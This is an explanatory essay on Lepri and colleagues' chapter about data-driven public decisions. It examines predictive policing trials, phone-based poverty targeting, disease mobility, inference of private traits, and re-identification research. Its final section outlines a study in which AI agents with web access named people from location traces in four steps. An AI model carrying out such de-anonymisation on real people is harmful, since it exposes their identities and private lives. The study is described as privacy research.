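# "The Tyranny of Data?" by Bruno Lepri and colleagues on the benefits and risks of data-driven decisions

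## What the chapter argues and what it means by a tyranny of data

*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016), a book chapter by Bruno Lepri, Jacopo Staiano and colleagues, is about governments and companies using algorithms that learn from records of people's behavior to guide decisions on matters such as policing, credit and disease control. The authors think such decisions could improve millions of lives, but they also fear a new kind of rule by experts. They propose three requirements meant to secure the benefits without such rule.

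In 2016 Lepri worked at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy, and Staiano worked at the company Fortia Financial Solutions. The other three authors, David Sangokoya, Emmanuel Letouzé and Nuria Oliver, belonged to Data-Pop Alliance, a think tank on big data and development with roots at MIT and Harvard. Letouzé also had a post at the MIT Media Lab. The text went online in December 2016, and Springer published it in 2017 as the opening chapter of *Transparent Data Mining for Big and Small Data*, edited by Tania Cerquitelli, Daniele Quercia and Frank Pasquale. Lepri now leads the Mobile and Social Computing Lab at Fondazione Bruno Kessler and is chief scientific officer of a generative AI start-up, according to the institute's *Bruno Lepri* page. Oliver directs the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, an AI research centre in Spain, and in 2024 the EU chose her to chair the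 working group on transparency for its code of practice on general-purpose AI.

### Algorithms for public goods

Human behavioural data are the records people leave in daily life, such as phone calls, card payments, movements around a city, and posts and "likes" on social media. These data used to be scarce, but companies now collect them continuously, mostly as a by-product of services they run for other reasons. For example, a phone operator that logs calls to bill for them also ends up with a rough record of where its customers sleep and work.

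Lepri and colleagues define a social good algorithm as one that strongly influences decisions about public goods and the allocation of resources to them. Their examples of public goods are public health, safety, access to finance and fair employment. They use the term loosely, for things in which the public has a stake, whereas an economist would not call a loan or a job a public good. The label "social good algorithm" depends only on the field in which an algorithm is used, so it also covers a program that sends police to the wrong streets.

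For what algorithms do in general, the authors borrow four functions from Nicholas Diakopoulos, who has written on how journalists can investigate algorithms:

- Classification sorts things into categories by their features, as a credit score sorts borrowers.
- Prioritisation ranks some items above others by set criteria. Google does this with web pages.
- Association finds correlations. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into the search engine.
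- Filtering lets information through or keeps it out, as a spam filter does.

Most of the chapter's examples are consumer services such as Netflix, Airbnb and Reddit, where a bad result usually does the user little harm. Bad results are more serious when a public body performs the same operations, for example by ranking neighbourhoods for police patrols as a search engine ranks web pages.

### Easterly's tyranny of experts

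The word "tyranny" comes from William Easterly, a New York University economist who spent 16 years at the World Bank and then turned against much of its thinking. In his 2014 book *The Tyranny of Experts*, he attacks what he calls the technocratic illusion, the belief that poor countries are poor because they lack expertise. Easterly says that "poverty is really about a shortage of rights", a line quoted in Duncan Green's 2014 review, *Bill Easterly's new book*.

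He gave malaria as an example in a radio interview, The Kojo Nnamdi Show's *Guest Host* (2014). He argued that the obstacle was governments that did not care about the poor, rather than a lack of apparent quick fixes such as insecticide-treated bed nets, because a colonial report of 1938 had already proposed some of the remedies people use today. In his view, experts who work with such governments wrongly think of themselves as neutral.

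Lepri and colleagues condense this into a cycle of three steps. Experts justify an intervention in technical terms, and the justification passes for objective. The intended beneficiaries cannot see how the decision was made. People who are harmed then have no redress against the experts or the powers that employ them. Lepri and colleagues do not explain why this is a cycle. Presumably, when nobody is held accountable for a failure, the experts keep their reputation for objectivity and carry it into the next project.

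### The Mubende evictions

The chapter's only example, taken from Easterly, is Mubende, a district in central Uganda. According to the chapter, a World Bank project aimed to raise the region's income by converting land to more valuable uses, and "as a direct result" government soldiers forced farmers from their homes so that a British company could plant trees. Easterly said on the radio that 20,000 farmers were forced out, that armed men burned houses and crops, and that an eight-year-old child died in the fire.

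Testimony supports the core of the story. For *The New Forests Company and its Uganda plantations*, an Oxfam case study, Grainger and Geary (2011) collected testimony that police and soldiers beat people, and that the evictions left homes burnt and crops cut down. None of the evictees they interviewed had received compensation. Some evictees also accused casual labourers who worked for the New Forests Company, a British firm. The company denied any part in the evictions. In a reply reproduced in Oxfam's *Investigation into the eviction of more than 20,000 Ugandans must ensure justice* (2011), it called the resettlements "legal, voluntary and peaceful". It cited audits by the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber plantations, and by the IFC (International Finance Corporation), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to and invests in private companies.

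The numbers need correcting. Grainger and Geary estimated that 22,500 people were evicted across two districts. About 7,400 of them lived in Mubende and the rest in neighbouring Kiboga. The company's figure for Mubende was 540 families, or about 2,700 people.

The World Bank's part was also smaller than the chapter implies, and it came later. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) hears complaints about projects that the IFC supports. According to its *Ombudsman Assessment Report* (2012), the land was a state forest reserve that the Ugandan government had licensed to the company, and Uganda's National Forestry Authority claims responsibility for the evictions. The Bank's money reached the company through a private equity fund called Agri-Vie. By CAO's figures, the IFC held 11.5% of the fund and the fund held 8.83% of the company, an indirect stake of about 1%.

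The dates also fit badly. The Mubende evictions were over by the end of February 2010. The IFC sent a mission in March and invested in the fund two months later, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IFC accused of standards breach over Ugandan land grab* (2011); CAO's *A Journey Toward Solutions* (2015) dates the investment to November. Either way, the IFC invested after the Mubende evictions, although those in Kiboga continued until July. A fairer charge is that the IFC invested despite knowing of the allegations. In its own assessment that same year, it said that only a full social audit could supply the evidence to negate them.

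Easterly writes that the World Bank promised an investigation that never happened, as Ridley reports in *Easterly's book on aid and autocracy*. IFC (2011) did commit itself to ensuring that the company undertook an independent and transparent review. The evictees got some redress through negotiation. They complained to CAO in December 2011, and the Mubende group and the company signed a settlement in July 2013. By May 2014, more than two years before Lepri and colleagues posted their text, evictees were building homes on 500 acres that their cooperative had bought, according to CAO's *Agreement between Mubende Community and New Forests Company in Uganda sees Community* (2014). CAO's *Dispute Resolution Conclusion Report* (2018) gives a final count of 576 acres and 453 resettled households, a little under half of the 940 households the community had said it had. Others remained on a waiting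 list. Each resettled household received a small building plot and one acre to farm. Grainger and Geary interviewed one man who had been allocated 31 acres in the reserve.

"Without redress" is therefore slightly too strong. CAO did not try to verify the complaints, and the parties agreed to shift the talks from rights violations and reparation to development benefits. The evictees had also asked for a review of the IFC's compliance with its own standards, but CAO offers such a review as an alternative to mediation, and they chose mediation. The IFC did revise its resettlement handbook in 2017, partly in response to the case.

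The corrected story arguably fits the chapter's argument better than the version it tells. HSBC, which owned a fifth of the company, had made its investment conditional on progress towards Forest Stewardship Council certification, and the auditors' report that the settlers had left voluntarily was a technical judgement that passed for an objective one. In Kiboga, the company paid for a population survey. Residents told Oxfam that the surveyors photographed them and recorded the value of their land and assets. Some took this as a sign that compensation was coming, but they received none. The company later said that it doubted the count and had never received the final report. The residents gave up detailed data about themselves and had no say in what anyone did with the data, which is closer to the chapter's subject than anything the World Bank did in Mubende.

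### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in order, the reasoning of Lepri and colleagues runs like this:

1. People who allocate public resources are often biased, and their decisions are often corrupt, inefficient or unjust as a result.
2. Algorithms that analyse behavioural data can improve those decisions.
3. When institutions adopt such algorithms from above, they repeat the pattern that Easterly found in development aid. This is the "tyranny of data".
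4. Society can avoid this tyranny by meeting three requirements: people own and control their data, algorithms are transparent and accountable, and volunteers try out policies in "living labs", communities that test new ideas in daily life.

The claim that human decision makers are biased is easy to accept, but it does not show that an algorithm would decide better, least of all one trained on past decisions by the same officials. Lepri and colleagues concede that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers. Their claim that algorithms improve on human decisions therefore has to rest on the studies of crime, poverty and disease that they cite.

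The chapter's moral force comes from its parallel with Easterly. Lepri and colleagues say they "can draw several parallels" but do not list them, though they can be worked out from the text. Experts and ordinary people alike take an algorithm's output to be objective. The people whose data go into it seldom know how it reaches a result. If the result is wrong, the model's complexity makes the cause hard to find, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The chapter defines the tyranny as a way of governing, the adoption of data-driven decisions under a top-down approach, so the same software could be part of a tyranny in one city and unobjectionable in another.

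Lepri and colleagues present the three requirements as both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. They call them "necessary" for realising the benefits of data-driven decisions while minimising the harm, and they conclude that "only when we honor these requirements" will society escape the tyranny of data. They also write that if the requirements are met, "we should be able to realize the positive potential" of these decisions, though the word "should" hedges this second claim somewhat.

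Different evidence would count against each claim. A single beneficial and harmless use of data that skipped one of the requirements would refute the claim that they are all necessary. Suppose a health ministry maps the spread of malaria using a phone company's totals, which don't identify any subscriber, without first running a trial with volunteers. It is hard to see what would be wrong with that. The authors could answer that they mean data-driven policy as a whole, where somebody will sooner or later abuse an unprotected system, but that is a weaker claim than the one they made.

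The three requirements are not sufficient if a system can meet them all and still do serious harm, and the Mubende evictions suggest how that could happen. The residents knew about the decision that mattered most, because ministers came in person and told them to leave by February. They had even won interim High Court orders restraining the company, but the company replied that evictions were solely the government's business. An agency and its software supplier could shift responsibility to each other in the same way, even if each were entirely open about its own part. "The Tyranny of Data?" does ask for accountability as well as transparency, so one can fairly say that this case fails its test. But then preventing such harm depends mostly on accountability, and on courts and regulators with the power to enforce it.

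### Testing the analogy

A forecast can help officials justify coercion, even though it coerces nobody by itself. Although Easterly's experts did not carry the guns that the farmers of Mubende faced, he accuses them of giving governments a justification. An official who wants to refuse a loan or stop a pedestrian can use a risk score in the same way. A map of likely burglaries has no effect until a police chief sends out patrols, but the definition of a social good algorithm covers only algorithms that already strongly influence decisions.

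This reply seems right, but it implies that repairing the algorithm will not be enough. If the harm comes from institutions that act on forecasts, the remedy has to bind those institutions. "Tyranny" is also a strong word for some of what the authors mean by it. A borrower whom one lender turns down can try another, at least until all the lenders use the same score.

Lepri and colleagues are also in an awkward position, as experts who offer mostly technical remedies: secure data stores, software that explains predictions, and platforms that run approved code on company servers. Several of the projects they present as models belong to their own institutions. Fondazione Bruno Kessler helped launch the living lab in Trento that they describe, and Data-Pop Alliance helps lead both the Open Algorithms project and an urban laboratory in Bogotá. The proposals may still be sound, but Lepri and colleagues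 are likely to judge them generously.

In defence of Lepri and colleagues, Easterly accepts technical help but objects to experts who decide for other people. He told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that he had "nothing against" aid that helps people to adopt useful technology, and he praised the spread of mobile phones in Africa, which he credited to local entrepreneurs. A remedy that lets people refuse to share their data, or asks volunteers to test a policy, takes at least some of the decision away from experts. The chapter also avoids a difficulty that the economist David Roodman raised against Easterly, that aid workers must sometimes choose between working alongside a bad government to save lives and walking away. Lepri and colleagues do not want anyone to give up using data, and they count a "missed chance for innovation" among the risks.

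The analogy is weakest on remedies. Easterly's remedy for Mubende is political. He said that with democratic rights the farmers could have protested and stopped the government, and that a free press would have dramatised the story. "The Tyranny of Data?" also ends with a hope for a data-enabled democracy that works against "tyrants and autocrats". But its requirements depend on a government that is willing to honour them, or on courts that can make it do so. Where those exist, people can invoke rights over data and a duty to explain decisions. The farmers in Mubende lost their land even though they had court orders.

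## Benefits claimed for policing, poverty and public health

"The Tyranny of Data?" describes benefits of algorithms in policing, in poverty measurement and credit, and in public health. For any of these benefits to be real, the data have to predict something, the prediction has to lead to a better decision than officials would otherwise have made, and the decision has to help people. Most of the studies in the chapter test only the prediction. Policing is the best area in which to examine the other two steps, because police forces have used such forecasts in practice and researchers have checked the results.

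### Crime hotspots in London

Lepri, Staiano and Oliver had worked on crime prediction themselves. In *Once Upon a Crime* (Bogomolov et al., 2014), they and their colleagues tried to predict from mobile phone activity which parts of London would have a lot of crime. The phone company Telefónica had divided the city into 124,119 cells. For every hour of three weeks, it estimated how many people were in each cell, how many of them were at home, at work or visiting, and their age and sex. The researchers used statistics drawn from these estimates, such as how much the share of people at home varied from day to day, to train a model to predict whether a cell would be a "hotspot" in January 2013, meaning that it had more than the median of five reported crimes.

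| Information given to the model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the larger class) | 53.15% | 0.50 |
| Official statistics | 62.18% | 0.58 |
| Phone data | 68.37% | 0.63 |
| Both | 69.54% | 0.64 |

AUC, the "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen hotspot higher than a randomly chosen cell that is not a hotspot. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has 1.

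Phone data clearly carry some information about crime, and more than official figures on housing, migration and unemployment, which governments update only every few years. But with an AUC of 0.64, the model would rank a random non-hotspot cell above a random hotspot more than a third of the time. The definition of a hotspot is also generous, since it treats a cell with six crimes the same as the worst cell, which had 289. The lowest count in the published distribution is one crime, so the researchers seem to have left out cells with none.

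They tested the model on a random fifth of the cells. Many of those cells presumably had neighbours in the training data, with similar streets and the same commuters, so this was an easier test than predicting an unfamiliar district. The test covered one city in one month, and two of the three weeks of phone data fell over Christmas and New Year, so it can't show whether the model would work in another city or at another time of year. It was also not quite a forecast, because the phone data ran until 5 January, into the month being predicted.

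A bigger gap is that the researchers don't say how well December's crime reports alone would have predicted January's crimes. They had been given those reports, and police already know where last month's crimes happened. The researchers argue that methods based on past crime fail in places without a record of it, which is a fair point but doesn't justify leaving out the comparison.

Lepri has since worked on the problem of relying on evidence from a single city. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (Luca, Campedelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey he co-wrote, describes a 2020 study of Bogotá, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles by De Nadai, Lepri and others. Data on people's movements improved the crime models there too. But De Nadai and colleagues found that neighbourhood conditions relate to crime very differently from one city to another, so a police force can't simply use a model trained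 elsewhere.

### Sending patrols to the boxes

"The Tyranny of Data?" cites evidence from Santa Cruz, California, where police reported a "dramatic reduction in burglaries" after adopting forecasting software. Lepri and colleagues also report that more than 50 US cities were using PredPol, a program that marks small boxes on a map where crime is most likely. A police force's own before-and-after figures can't show what would have happened without the software. Two randomised trials could have provided stronger evidence, but the chapter doesn't report either of them.

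PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the risk of another one in the same place for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The model estimates the rate of crime in box *n* at time *t* as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, and the added risk fades at rate ω. For each shift, the software lists the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

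In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested this model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Some of them were developers of the software. Each day officers got a map chosen at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, without knowing that there were two kinds. Over 510 days, 4.2% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes and 2.2% inside those of the analysts, who spent up to two hours a day on the task. The software therefore did roughly twice as well, although about 96% of crimes still happened outside its boxes.

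The same trial produced a much-quoted estimate of a 7.4% fall in crime, but the evidence for it is weaker. The figure comes from a regression of daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the algorithm's boxes, and it compares average patrols with no directed patrols. The estimated effect for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the two estimates differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, with a standard error of nearly 0.7, so the trial doesn't show that the algorithm's map cut crime more than the analysts' did. Officers also went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and presumably they had more on days with less crime, which would produce the same correlation even if the patrols had no effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates the programme "Promising", wrongly gives the 7.4% as a reduction compared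 with the analysts' patrols.

The other trial took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three police districts used monthly forecasts of property crime, and three similar districts sent extra patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND, the research organisation that published *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), found no statistical evidence that crime fell more where police had the forecasts. With six districts, the trial could have detected only a large effect. The experiment also went badly, because the planning meetings never happened and officers' hours on the project fell by more than 60%. Two of the districts with forecasts had 35% less property crime than their controls in the first four months, but officers were putting in the most hours then, which may explain the difference better than the forecasts do.

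The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested only the accuracy of 23,631 predictions that PredPol, since renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift.

That number makes the software look worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day in a town that had 336 crimes of the relevant types in ten months, so even if every crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of those crimes that the software predicted, which The Markup puts at 34 of 336, or 10%. The reporters judged this slightly better than picking places at random, and pointed out that officers notice local patterns anyway. Plainfield's police said they had never used the predictions to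 direct patrols, so the test can't show whether such patrols would have prevented crimes. The reporters also asked 37 other departments for an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction, and none could name one.

Most of the predictive policing programs that the chapter highlights have since ended. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in 2020, and Los Angeles no longer has a contract with Geolitica, which planned to cease operations at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a competitor, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

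### Chicago's list and the law

The chapter also mentions Chicago, where police paid particular attention to people flagged by a risk analysis. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the list of flagged people, which named 426 in March 2013. The model predicted a person's risk of being killed, based on how many of the people arrested with them had later become homicide victims and how many of their co-arrestees' own co-arrestees had.

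People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and Saunders and colleagues suspect that some officers used the list as a source of leads. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling. Headquarters gave district commanders almost no direction on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

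Saunders and colleagues also explain why better prediction need not reduce crime. If a method that used to find one future killer among 100,000 people now found six, it would have improved by 500%. But it would still miss nearly all of a typical city's killers, and police would have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach those six. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019 after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The Office's concerns included unreliable scores and poorly trained officers.

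Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen. It is unclear whether it would have stopped Chicago's first list, which predicted victims and which police staff reviewed by hand.

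American opinion remains divided. Jillian Snider, writing for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, says in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) that the approach "holds promise" if police confirm that the tools work. She treats the more transparent kinds of place-based forecasting as an extension of hot spot policing, which has strong evidence behind it. This seems a reasonable summary of the trials. Extra patrols in high-crime places reduce crime, but nobody has shown convincingly that using an algorithm to choose the places reduces it further.

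### Poverty maps and cash aid

The chapter's case is stronger on poverty, largely because the alternative is often no data. Many poor countries seldom run household surveys, but their phone operators keep call detail records, which show who contacted whom, when, and through which tower. *Predicting Poverty and Wealth from Mobile Phone Metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) used such records for 1.5 million people in Rwanda, along with interviews with 856 of them about their possessions. A model trained on those interviews predicted an individual's wealth with a correlation of 0.68. Averaged over districts, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.92 with the government's household survey, because individual errors tend to cancel out.

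Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used phone records to target cash aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose 100 of the country's poorest cantons and used the records to find the poorest applicants there. They paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in rural areas the phone model distinguished the poorest people from the rest with an AUC of 0.70. Choosing people by prefecture, the larger administrative unit, had an AUC of 0.64, and choosing by canton had one of 0.59. The phone model also reduced exclusion errors, in which a programme leaves out people poor enough to qualify, by 4–21% compared with geographic methods.

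Togo would have had more accurate options than the phone model if it had kept a full register of households. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, who evaluated the programme in *Nature* in 2022, estimated that the model made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that need such a register. In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) compared three ways of identifying the households that a programme for the very poorest had chosen. Phone records reached an AUC of 0.68, against 0.71 for a consumption survey and 0.73 for a list of assets. In Bangladesh, Aiken, Blumenstock and others found in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025) that a household survey was the most accurate method, but phone data were cheaper to use at scale.

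Some errors don't show up in these scores. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) points out that people without access to a phone could not receive Togo's payments. The model was also less accurate in some regions than in others, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

There is evidence from Togo on whether the decision helped people, which is rare in this field. In a randomised trial that Aiken and colleagues reported in 2023, recipients said in surveys that they had better food security and mental health than people who had not yet been paid. The researchers could not detect this improvement from phone records alone. The records could distinguish richer people from poorer ones, but could not show whether a poor person's life had improved over a few months. A government that used phone data both to hand out aid and to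 judge its effects would have wrongly concluded that the money had no effect.

Phone-based credit scoring has a similar appeal, since ordinary credit scores require a financial history that many people lack. Björkegren and Grissen (2020) found that borrowers in the riskiest fifth by their model's scores were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. This is useful to a lender, but whether an extra loan helps the borrower depends on its price and on what happens if they can't repay.

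### Malaria, COVID-19 and influenza

People carry diseases as they travel, so phone location records should help predict where infections will appear. In *Quantifying the Impact of Human Mobility on Malaria* (2012), Wesolowski, Buckee and colleagues tracked nearly 15 million Kenyan phones for a year and combined the journeys with a malaria map to estimate which areas exported parasites, in travellers' blood, and which imported them. The area around Lake Victoria was a major exporter and Nairobi an importer. These estimates could affect decisions about where to spray, because spraying in Nairobi does little about infections that people catch at the lake. But they did not test whether a campaign guided by their map would prevent more malaria than an ordinary one.

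COVID-19 gave governments a reason to try such data on a large scale. Oliver, Lepri, Letouzé and others argued in *Science Advances* in 2020 that aggregated phone data could show whether people were staying at home, help forecast outbreaks and let officials judge the effect of restrictions. They also wrote that few governments were ready to do this, and pointed to a lack of technical skills in government, difficulty getting companies' data and worries about privacy.

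Phone location data were useful at first. Badr, Gardner and colleagues found that in 25 hard-hit US counties in the spring of 2020, COVID-19 cases grew more slowly after people moved around less. Badr and Gardner found a much weaker relationship in data from later that year. One likely reason is that people had changed how they behaved when they met, for example by wearing masks, which location data don't show.

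Google Flu Trends is a better-known case of the same problem. The chapter includes it among its examples but omits its failure, which would have illustrated the chapter's point about the risks of trusting data. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani had shown in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projections from official figures a couple of weeks old were more accurate. Google changed its search engine often, and people also searched for flu when it was in the news. The company stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, more than a year before the chapter appeared.

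### Predicting individual lives

Lepri and colleagues also hope that phones could reveal mental illness before a crisis, and cite studies that recognised stress, low mood and bipolar disorder from phone use. However, Xu and colleagues found in *GLOBEM* (2022) that published methods for detecting depression from phones and wearable devices worked poorly on new groups of students.

Prediction may have a more general limit. Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and around 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple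 model that used four variables chosen by an expert. Lepri and Oliver later cited this study as evidence of a limit on prediction.

It counts against the chapter's optimism about tools that predict one person's future, such as Chicago's list, but it doesn't refute the poverty maps, which average over thousands of people and describe the present. More data of the usual kinds may not fix the tools that make individual predictions.

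### Whose good?

Even when a forecast is accurate and the response is effective, the question of who benefits remains. Linnet Taylor raised this question about phone data in *The ethics of big data as a public good* (2016). She contrasted the claim that companies must share such data because of its humanitarian value with the conflicting rights and duties of everyone involved. Ben Green argued more broadly in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) that computer scientists who work for "social good" rarely say what they mean by it, and so take political positions without defending them.

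Benefits are harder to judge in policing than in poverty relief because people may disagree about the goal. In Togo, almost everyone can agree that money should go to the poorest. But in a neighbourhood with many burglaries, one resident may want more patrols while another, whose son the police keep stopping, wants fewer, even if both accept that the forecast is right. Chicago's list could count as a success if the aim was to arrest people for shootings, but not if it was to keep those 426 people alive.

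A crime forecast does not have to lead to policing. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Markup that "the problem with predictive policing is the policing part." The Markup reports that an analysis in Newark, New Jersey, found that many aggravated assaults happened around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces.

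Lepri and colleagues offer a procedure, their three requirements, without calling data-driven policy good or bad or saying whose good should count. The procedure is sensible where people can choose to take part, as applicants for cash aid do. It works less well for policing, because people on a police list can't withdraw from it, and volunteers for a trial are unlikely to include those who most distrust the police. Someone still has to decide between the two neighbours, and elected officials should do it.

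Lepri has since become more cautious about this use of data. Luca, Lepri and colleagues warn that using phone, location and social media data to predict crime could greatly increase surveillance where governments do not protect civil and political rights.

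## Privacy, data ownership and living labs

Lepri and colleagues describe two ways the records behind such surveillance can expose a person. Someone can use them to infer a fact the person never disclosed, such as their sexual orientation. Someone can also re-identify the person by working out which record in a dataset without names is theirs, and so learn everything else in that record. As a first remedy, Lepri and colleagues propose that companies and governments use personal information only with explicit consent, and that it be "owned and controlled by individuals". This protects people much more against re-identification than against inference.

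### Inferring what people never disclosed

The chapter's main example of inference comes from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The researchers took the Facebook "Likes" of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 per person on average, and built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed each row into at most 100 summary scores and used these to predict what the volunteers had said about themselves in profiles and surveys. The model scored 95% at telling African Americans from white Americans, 88% at telling gay men from heterosexual men, and 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans. It scored 60% at telling whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21, where guessing would score 50%.

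Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely mostly on weaker, indirect signs, such as liking Britney Spears. Avoiding explicitly gay pages was not enough for users to keep their sexual orientation private.

The percentages are AUCs, the measure used above for crime hotspots. The 88% is the share of random pairs, one gay man and one heterosexual man, that the model ranks correctly, not the share of flagged men who are gay. In this sample, 4.3% of the men were gay, going by the sex they said they were interested in, so 10,000 such men would include 430 gay men and 9,570 heterosexual men. Suppose the model flags 80% of the gay men and, wrongly, 20% of the heterosexual men, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.88 allows. It then flags 344 gay men and 1,914 heterosexual men, so about 15% of the flagged men are gay. With a stricter threshold,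 a larger share of the flagged men would be gay, but the model would miss more gay men.

An advertiser would still be happy with a list in which gay men are three and a half times as common as usual. Kosinski and colleagues point out that a prediction can threaten a person's freedom or life even if it is wrong, so where homosexuality is a crime, the 1,914 men wrongly predicted to be gay are in danger too.

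Language models have since made this kind of inference cheap. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Staab and others in which models inferred traits such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The models were correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

### From a unique record to a name

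The chapter bases its discussion of re-identification on two studies led by the computer scientist Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) used the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, did the same with three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops and found that four points singled out 90% of them.

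The researchers explain the method with the example of Scott, who went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data did both, that customer is Scott, and anyone who knows about these two visits can see all his other purchases. The researchers repeated this search for many people, using purchases drawn at random from each person's record, and counted how often exactly one record matched.

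Making the data less precise gave people only limited protection. The researchers grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and gave prices only as broad ranges. With four data points, they could then single out fewer than 15% of people, but with ten they could still single out more than 80%.

Putting a name to a unique record, however, takes outside information. The searcher in the example starts with Scott's name and two of his errands, which somebody has to learn from a social media post, from a receipt or by following him. The chapter skips this step when it says that four points "uniquely identify" people. Oliver, Matic and Frias-Martinez (2015), in *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, went further and wrote that mobility data can be used to identify users "with an accuracy of 95%". The studies measured how many people have a distinctive trace, which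 is an upper limit on how many an attacker could identify with those four points. The researchers did not try to find out who the people were.

The share also varies with the data. In phone records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and further points raised this only to about 80%, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015). A larger population protects people less than one might expect. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021), Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye found that four points could still single out up to 93% of people. Even their lowest estimate of the risk, 22%, was far above the 5% that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

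In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), three specialists in anonymisation, sharply criticised the card study. They argued that the 1.1 million cardholders were probably only part of the country's population, so a customer who is unique in the data may match someone outside it. They also thought that an attacker would struggle to collect the dates, shops and prices of a particular person's purchases. Their main complaint was that the researchers had blurred the data badly, using fixed ranges regardless of who remained unique afterwards.

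They illustrated their point with nearly 4 million Californian hospital records from 2009. The state had masked some details, so they filled these in with plausible invented values. Someone who knew a patient's demographic details, hospital, season of admission and length of stay could single out the patient's record in almost 75% of cases. They then applied k-anonymity, a standard method which groups similar records and makes their values less specific until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. No record remained unique, and an attacker's chance of picking the right one fell to 1 in k.

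De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, replied that the hospital data bore "no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets", on which such methods fail. This seems right, because each hospital record had nine attributes that an outsider might know, whereas every purchase in a card history is a possible clue. Hiding Scott among two other customers would mean blurring the data until three whole shopping histories looked alike, which would leave little of use. K-anonymity has another weakness, which Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge. If all three patients in a group have cancer, an attacker learns that a patient has cancer without knowing which record is theirs. They recommend another method that mixes the diagnoses within each group.

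Work since 2025 has narrowed the gap between being unique and being named. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports reversing the anonymisation of a public release of 100,000 people's movements in Japan, though this was a "structural" re-identification, a step short of putting names to the traces. Thees and colleagues did get names. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland, simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces, and gave the traces to AI agents with web access. The agents:

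1. found where the phone spent its nights and its working days;
2. turned those places into addresses;
3. checked a federal register to see whether the home was a single-family house or a block of flats;
4. searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who fitted both addresses.

The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly, taking an average of 17 minutes and costing $2.24 per person. The researchers could find a unique name by hand for only 25 of the 43, so the agents found most of the names that could be found. A 2007 attempt with GPS traces and an online phone directory had named about 5% of 172 drivers. But the new sample is small, and real traces would have been noisier, though they would also have included more places such as gyms and restaurants.

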